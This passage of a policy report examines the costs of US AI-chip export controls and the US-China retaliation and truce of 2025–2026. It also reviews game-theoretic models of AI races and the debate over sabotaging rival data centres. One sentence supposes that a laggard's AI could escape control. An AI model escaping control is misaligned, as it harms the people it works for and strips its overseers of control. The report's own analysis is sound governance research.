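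Foreign suppliers gain when the controls bind only American ones. Crosignani and colleagues found that after a listing, the revenue of suppliers in allied countries rose by about 14% to 17% relative to similar firms. The effect was much smaller, and uncertain, when they included suppliers from all countries outside the United States. They cite the example of the Dutch toolmaker ASML, which sold more to China while American toolmakers faced restrictions. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 49% in the first half of 2024, partly because ASML was filling old orders.

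Complying with the rules also costs small companies proportionately more. Suppose every data-centre operator needs to spend at least $3 million a year on lawyers, licence applications and checks on who owns its customers. For a company with $10 billion of revenue, that is 0.03%, but for one with $50 million it is 6%, which could be its whole profit. A small operator may sensibly refuse all Chinese customers, including lawful ones. Large companies would therefore have an advantage even if the rules treated all companies equally, which the November 2026 rule does not.

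### Countries caught in between

The November rule's licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil exempts American companies. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warned that the rule could raise the cost of Thai data centres and give American cloud firms an advantage over other operators.

The first visible losses are in projects planned around Chinese customers. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, which gives a rough idea of the scale but measures the value of contracts rather than lost profit. Some operators will find new tenants, but others borrowed to build for a customer they can no longer serve, under rules that the US government had rewritten twice in less than two years.

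The United States has asked its allies to give up sales too. The Netherlands and Japan restricted chipmaking tools in 2023, but South Korea and Germany had not adopted similar controls when CSIS wrote *Collateral Damage*. American toolmakers have an interest in this pressure because Dutch or Japanese competitors will take their customers if those competitors can sell where American companies can't.

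Japan and South Korea risk more than lost tool sales. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened economic retaliation if Japan tightened its controls further, and that Toyota feared losing access to Chinese minerals. Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China that depend on American machines. In August 2025 the US government said it would end their standing permission to bring in such machines. It then approved licences for 2026 only, so the two companies have to plan factories that last for decades without knowing whether they can bring in machines after that year.

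### Retaliation and a truce

China's early responses were limited. According to CSIS, Beijing banned some sales of memory chips made by the American company Micron in May 2023, then let a deadline pass without approving Intel's purchase of an Israeli chipmaker. It also required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and later extended the requirement to graphite. At the time, China produced about 90% of the world's gallium and 60% of its germanium.

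Micron's revenue fell 49% in the financial year of the ban. The ban can't have contributed much to the fall, though CSIS thinks it probably contributed. The financial year ended in August, about three months after the ban, and memory prices had collapsed well before the ban.

The exchanges then became faster and more serious. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, China in principle banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, lasers and chipmaking machines. Ford closed a Chicago factory for about a week that May because it lacked rare-earth magnets. China introduced the licences mainly in response to President Trump's tariffs, so not all of the damage should be counted as a cost of chip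 controls.

On 30 September 2025 the US government published its rule on affiliates of companies on its export restriction lists. The rule applies when listed companies' combined stakes in a business reach 50%. If one listed company owned 30% of a toolmaker and another owned 20%, the toolmaker would face the same restrictions as its owners. Exporters would have to trace the ownership of every customer, through several layers if necessary.

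The rule would have covered Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, because its Chinese owner was on the Entity List. The Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia on the day the rule was published, citing bad management. Court documents later showed that American officials had told the Dutch months earlier that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to leave before the company could get an exemption. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries ran short of parts.

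On 9 October, China expanded its rare-earth controls. It claimed authority over foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value, much as the United States does over foreign chips made with American technology. Exports for making advanced chips would need case-by-case approval. The next day, Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to a truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, cut a tariff by ten percentage points and paused port fees on Chinese ships. China suspended its October controls, promised to buy American soybeans and paused its own port fees. In November it also suspended its near-ban on gallium and the other materials.

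The US affiliates rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed its return by two months. China extended its own suspensions at about the same time.

| Country | Suspended measure | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Affiliates rule | 10 January 2027 |
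| China | Rare-earth rules of October 2025, and controls on some industrial diamonds and battery technology | 10 January 2027 |
| China | Ban on exports of goods with military uses to 16 American organisations | Early January 2027 |
| China | Near-ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States; stricter checks on graphite | 27 January 2027 |

AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports the rare-earth extension. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) adds that exporters must still apply for permission to supply the 16 organisations. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives the date for the metals. Each government has kept its most important controls. The United States still restricts AI chips and chipmaking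 tools. China still requires licences under its April 2025 rare-earth rules and bans exports to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

The truce has made the Entity List weaker than Washington intended, because for more than a year a listed company has been able to buy through an unlisted subsidiary. That is a loss for a government that considers the list necessary, although it doesn't appear in any company's accounts.

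The truce hasn't stopped new chip controls. The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Five days later China extended the suspension on metals anyway. Beijing may have judged that a truce was worth more than immediate retaliation, or it may be waiting for January.

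China is also preparing controls on its own AI. On 16 October 2026 it proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply when restricted models are deployed abroad, but not when foreigners use them through a website, app or programming interface. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Because the draft exempts technology that developers have already made public, American users of Chinese open-weight models would lose little at first. But future open-source exports of the listed technologies would still need a simplified licence, so Chinese officials could delay a release that American companies were counting on.

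### Which costs are measured

The most reliable figures come from companies' accounts, such as Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge for the H20 chip. The New York Fed study is strong evidence that suppliers lose revenue and jobs when Washington puts their customers on an export restriction list, but weaker evidence of the total loss in dollars.

Companies' forecasts are less reliable, but they can be more informative than the government's. Applied Materials, a large American toolmaker, expected the affiliates rule to reduce its revenue by about $600 million in its 2026 financial year. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that suspending the rule would avoid 245 licence applications, which at its figure of about half an hour each is roughly 121 hours of work nationwide. This estimate leaves out the time spent tracing customers' owners and, more importantly, the lost sales.

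Estimates of the cost to the whole industry are mostly guesses. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), modelled a complete end to American chip sales in China. In the first year, American companies would lose $77 billion of revenue, cut research by $14 billion and support over 80,000 fewer jobs. South Korean companies would gain the most, $21 billion, and Chinese ones $9 billion. But the research and job figures follow from ITIF's assumptions that research spending would stay at 17.7% of revenue and that jobs would fall as fast as sales. The actual controls are also much narrower than a complete ban. In ITIF's mildest case, where American companies lose 10% of their Chinese revenue, the loss is $7.7 billion.

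ITIF also expected the American chip industry's annual revenue to reach about $396 billion five years after its 2024 baseline if sales to China continued. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia alone has revenue of $463 billion a year, almost none of it from China. Because ITIF's model missed the AI boom, it is of little use for estimating what the controls cost during that boom. CSIS made a similar mistake when it suggested that Qualcomm might lose more than $10 billion of revenue in 2024 because Huawei had begun making its own phone chips. Qualcomm's revenue rose by about $3 billion that financial year.

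Nobody has measured how much small cloud companies spend on compliance, how much American developers save on chips, or how many foreign governments now hesitate to depend on American suppliers. The largest unknown is the value of the lost Chinese market. Huang put it at $50 billion a year, but he is a seller with an interest in a high estimate. Beijing also discourages purchases, so some of those sales would probably not return if the United States lifted its controls.

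## Does weakening a rival make the race safer?

Supporters of denying resources to rivals say that a lead gives the leader time for safety work, while critics say that hostile measures make a race more dangerous. Economists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models of AI races in which both effects can occur. The models can't predict what a particular export control will do, but they help identify the conditions under which it would reduce the danger.

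### A race that careless teams can win

The best-known model is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which reflects resources such as talent and money. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

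score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI turns out well rather than causing a disaster. Each team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − enmity if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

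Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, but the second team can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. To do so, the second team has to set its own safety just below the leader's safety minus the gap in capability. It compares two payoffs:

overtaking = leader's safety − gap

letting the leader win = (1 − enmity) × leader's safety

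These are equal when enmity × leader's safety = gap. The most safety the leader can choose without tempting the second team to overtake is therefore:

leader's safety = gap / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The second team would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to overtake, which would give it a payoff of 0.2. It can get the same payoff by staying behind (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the second team would overtake, because it could get nearly 0.3 by doing so but only 0.25 by staying behind.

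| | Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Restriction doubles the gap | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Restriction doubles the gap and enmity | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

In this model, denial makes the race safer only if it increases the gap by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their reasoning also works if enmity differs between teams. In that case, only the second team's enmity matters, because that team decides whether to cut corners. If the second team is Chinese, Chinese fears about losing to America, rather than American fears about losing to China, limit the leader's safety.

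Denying a rival resources also helps only if that rival is the one limiting the leader's safety. Suppose the leader is American, and a Chinese developer trails it by 0.2 with enmity of 0.5. A second American developer trails by only 0.05, but its enmity is 0.1 because it could tolerate losing to another American company. The Chinese developer limits the leader's safety to 0.4, and the second American developer limits it to 0.5. If a restriction doubles the gap with China, the Chinese limit rises to 0.8, but the leader can raise its safety only to 0.5 because the second American developer now sets the limit.

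Reducing enmity can improve safety as much as increasing the gap. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to the model under which the winner gives part of its enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the developers mind the donations only a fifth as much as a disaster. By the paper's formula, enmity of 0.5 effectively falls to about 0.28. With the original gap of 0.2, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72, nearly as much as if the gap had doubled. Companies could plausibly share profits this way, but it is harder to see how a government would share a military advantage.

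### When rivals can't see each other

The result changes if each team knows only its own capability. For two teams, Armstrong and colleagues find:

safety = own capability / (1 + enmity), up to a maximum of 1

A team with a capability of 0.9 and enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.6. The formula no longer includes the gap between the teams' capabilities, because neither team knows it. If enmity doubles to 1, safety falls to 0.45. A restriction that weakened the rival without the leader noticing would therefore not increase safety, but any hostility it caused would still reduce it. A well-publicised restriction might work better, since the leader would lower its estimate of the rival's capability. The formula doesn't cover that case, because it assumes both teams' capabilities come from the same range.

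Secrecy can make the race safer or more dangerous. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the formulas give an average chance of disaster of 42% if all capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own. The chance is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, because the average gain from cutting corners is then too small. With high enough enmity and a wider range of capabilities, the race is more dangerous when capabilities are public than when they are private, because a leader that sees a close rival takes more risks.

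Emery-Xu, Park and Trager are more favourable to openness in *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). They find that revealing capabilities reduces risk unless the rivalry is very intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory, according to a summary by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023).

Chip controls can widen an American developer's lead over a rival while making that lead harder to measure. The high end of Epoch AI's range for the number of smuggled chips is more than five times the low end, and a developer working out how much time it can spend on safety has to allow for the high end.

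### Would a leader slow down?

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once, but real developers watch their competitors and can change speed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do this. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm at full speed. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. The firms can race or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

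What they do depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. When the rate of disaster is constant, the two boundaries are:

lower boundary = (1 − safety speed) × (gain from own progress − loss from rival's progress)

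upper boundary = (1 − safety speed) × gain from own progress

Suppose safety research moves at half of full speed, the gain is 2 and the loss is 1. The boundaries are then 0.5 and 1. At a disaster rate of 0.8, two equal firms can keep each other to a safe pace, because each knows that if it starts racing, the other will too.

Fudenberg and Koh don't model export controls, but their profit formula can show what happens if a restriction stops one firm's progress completely. With a disaster rate of 0.8 and a discount rate of 3, the remaining firm gets 1 / (3 − 2 × 0.5) = 0.50 from pacing and 1 / (3 − 2 + 0.8) = 0.56 from racing, so it races. It would choose to pace only if the disaster rate were above 1. At the same rates, two equal firms get 0.40 each from pacing and 0.36 each from racing. They have less to lose by slowing down because each firm's progress reduces the other's profits.

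This is a serious problem for the argument that a safe lead produces caution, because a company that wants only profit still has a reason to hurry after its rival has gone. The result would be different for a developer that cared about people outside the company or was required by law to slow down. All of the rates here are invented, and nobody knows which side of the boundaries real AI development is on.

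In this model, secrecy is harmful because a firm that can hide its best models for a while can build up a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of danger, pacing therefore lasts only if that delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators in companies to shorten it.

A lead can also have different effects on the two sides. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two countries that can either race or pause. When the countries are almost level and don't fear disaster enough, both race. With a larger gap, under some conditions the leader pauses but the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers.

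How much this matters depends on who can cause a disaster. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner can, so a desperate laggard is harmless as long as it stays behind. If a laggard's AI could also escape control or help someone make a weapon, a restriction might make the leader more careful without making the world safer.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, doubts that fear of disaster would restrain anyone once a race is under way. If a country would suffer equally whether its own AI or its rival's went wrong, waiting wouldn't protect it from the rival's mistakes. Its decision would therefore depend on the fear of coming second, whatever the size of the disaster. This conclusion rests on Tan's assumption that the loser gets almost nothing. A government that repeatedly says it is seeking permanent dominance gives its rival more reason to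 believe that assumption.

### Fewer racers, or the same racers with less

A restriction might push a developer out of the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how the number of competing companies affects their speed. The calculation covers a "takeoff" period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each company decides what share of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable.

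| Companies | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A company in this model accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the risk by enough. The required reduction is:

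N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. κ is the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates, 7.5% a month, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize. For three companies with a prize share of one half, the required reduction is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule it is 0.25%, because the companies arrive together and none can take the prize from another by hurrying. With two companies and no common rule, the required reduction is 5%, so removing one company helps, but much less than a common rule for all three.

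Voluntary restraint by one company reduces the risk slightly less than removing a company does. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half of their compute on capability research, and chose the value of κ that makes them do so. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends on these inputs. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still reduces it to about 4%, so the benefit shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the companies choose the assumed research share.

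In Gan's model, all the companies are in one country, and each keeps the same compute when another leaves the race. Real chip controls redirect some chips to the remaining developers, which could then move faster. Most controls also delay the targeted developer instead of removing it from the race.

Under Gan's contest formula, arriving a month earlier raises a company's chance of winning the prize by about 1.9 percentage points if it is level with its rival, 1.5 points if it is already a year ahead, and 0.9 points if it is two years ahead. On these estimates, delaying a rival by a few months would barely reduce the leader's reason to hurry.

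Gan also finds that companies would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. Sharing findings this way is nearly the opposite of denying rivals resources. But real companies publish late and withhold some findings, and Gan doesn't account for the help their publications would give foreign rivals.

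*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that share a fixed pool of resources. In its model, adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed. That result favours concentrating chips in fewer companies. Export controls don't necessarily do that, since the chips China can't buy may go to five competing American developers.

They also find that giving every firm more resources always speeds up AI development but can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the size of the market. The University of Chicago's Harris School, where two of the three researchers work, says extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each has enough for both speed and precautions (UChicago Harris, 2026). Taking resources away from a small group of developers could therefore make them less safe.

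Jensen and colleagues asked directly what happens when compute becomes more expensive. Developers in their model buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. More capable systems may also be harder to make safe. If a developer changes both uses of compute by the same factor, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by:

factor^(a − t × b)

a measures how much safety improves with compute, b measures how much performance does, and t measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Suppose a and b are both 0.5 and a developer has to halve its compute. If t is 1.5, the odds of a safe outcome improve by about 19%, because the weaker system is much easier to make safe. If t is 0.5, the odds get about 16% worse, because the loss of safety research outweighs that benefit. Expensive compute therefore makes identical developers safer only if t is greater than a / b, and nobody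 has measured t for frontier AI.

Jensen and colleagues found that making compute slightly cheaper for only one of two equal developers can reduce safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's plain-language summary, explains that whichever developer falls behind may give up safety to catch up. A very large discount makes the race almost completely safe, because the rival can no longer compete.

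Export controls can raise the price of compute in China and lower it in the United States, and in this model these changes may have opposite effects on safety. According to the summary, price changes alone don't look very promising, and discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work better. An export licence that depended on safety tests would use the same principle.

### The option of sabotage

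Developers in these models can only choose how quickly or carefully to work. In reality, a government that expects to lose can also attack the leader's data centres, power supply or staff. Scholars of international relations call an attack preventive when a country launches it because it expects to be weaker later. Resource denial is meant to make a rival weaker later, so it can give that rival a reason to attack.

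A government that thinks only about costs and benefits would sabotage the leader if:

chance of losing × harm from losing × share of that chance removed by sabotage > cost of sabotage

Suppose losing the race would do a developer 100 units of harm, sabotaging its rival would cut its chance of losing by a fifth, and the expected downside of sabotage, including retaliation, is 12 units. With a 50% chance of losing, sabotage prevents 10 units of expected harm, so it isn't worthwhile. If a restriction raises the chance of losing to 80%, sabotage prevents 16 units and becomes worthwhile. The same restriction might have made the leader more careful in a model without sabotage.

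Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor is a well-known precedent for a country attacking after it lost access to a resource. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, which in practice cut off the American oil that had made up most of Japan's purchases. Japan's leaders decided they had to fight before their reserves ran out, and attacked that December. The comparison with chips is limited, because Japan had already been at war in China for four years, and a navy can't sail without oil, whereas a country without the best chips can still use older ones. The case shows that denial can bring forward an attack by a country already willing to fight, but not that chip controls are likely to do so.

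Export controls could make a war over Taiwan more likely. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in 2025 that cutting China off from TSMC's best chips reduces what China would lose if a war destroyed TSMC's factories. China would still lose many ordinary chips and much of its foreign trade in a war, so the controls remove only one of its several reasons to avoid one.

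The most developed argument about sabotage is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They argue that a major power would try to stop a rival from gaining AI that could dominate it. The power would spy on the rival's project, damage it with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, bomb its data centres. The rival could do the same, so neither could safely rush for superintelligence. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the great powers.

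Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to make the standoff more stable. Governments would make clear which projects would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what goes on inside them. They also support strict control of chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. If their argument is right, the United States can't turn a chip advantage into lasting dominance over China, because China would attack before the advantage became decisive. Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures Project has also described how threats against data centres might sustain cooperation.

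Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected in 2025 to comparing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a country threatens to retaliate if it is attacked, whereas MAIM requires it to strike first, on the territory of a nuclear power that has not attacked anyone. A government might reasonably doubt that its rival would dare to do this, and go ahead with its AI project.

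David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argued that deterrence requires each side to know which step would trigger an attack and to notice in time that the other has taken it. AI progress is gradual, and much of it is in software, which satellites can't photograph. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja have replied that deterrence can work without perfect information or precise red lines.

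Past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that sabotage might delay a determined country without stopping it. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed around 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges in about 2009, but Iran replaced them and expanded its programme. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more people and money into a secret weapons programme. An AI developer with several data centres and copies of its models might recover faster.

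The critics argue persuasively that the threat of sabotage would not reliably keep the peace. But a government that fails to frighten its rival into stopping could still attack, even with a poor chance of success. A country that restricts its rival's resources therefore can't assume that the rival will accept defeat or that mutual fear will keep both of them careful.

### When denial helps and when it harms

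Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Suppose strict enforcement of the chip controls added three months, as one of the earlier estimates implies. If the capability gap in the model by Armstrong and colleagues is proportional to months of lead, it would widen by 43%. The leader would become safer only if enmity rose by less than 43%, for example from 0.5 to less than about 0.71. Nobody has measured China's enmity, so it is unknown whether a restriction of this size would make the leader safer.

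A restriction that added 14 months would triple the gap. If enmity started at 0.5, it could at most double, because in the model no country prefers a disaster to its rival's victory. The leader would therefore become safer however much the restriction angered China. Jensen's warning about small advantages similarly suggests that a half-enforced restriction could be worse than either a very strict one or none. But a very strict restriction also gives the target the strongest motive for sabotage, so the case for it depends on the target being unable or unwilling to attack.

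Denying a rival resources helps most when the rival is the leader's closest dangerous competitor, both sides can see roughly how large the gap is, and the leader has to use some of its lead for safety. The leading American developers now compete closely with one another, and no law makes them slow down together. Widening their lead over China might therefore do little more than give them more chips to race each other with.

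It also helps if the rival can tolerate losing. Jensen and colleagues describe a model by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager in which a leader that is far enough ahead gains by sharing some technology with a rival that agrees to leave the race. A government could combine restrictions with such an offer, for example access to medicines developed with AI and to models for civilian use. The lead would then reduce the leader's hurry without making defeat look ruinous to its rival.

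Denying a rival resources is most likely to do harm when it widens the gap only slightly, leads the rival to hide its compute and comes with talk of permanent dominance. The rival would then be close enough to catch up by taking fewer safety precautions, and would have more reason to try. If it gave up, it might turn to sabotage.
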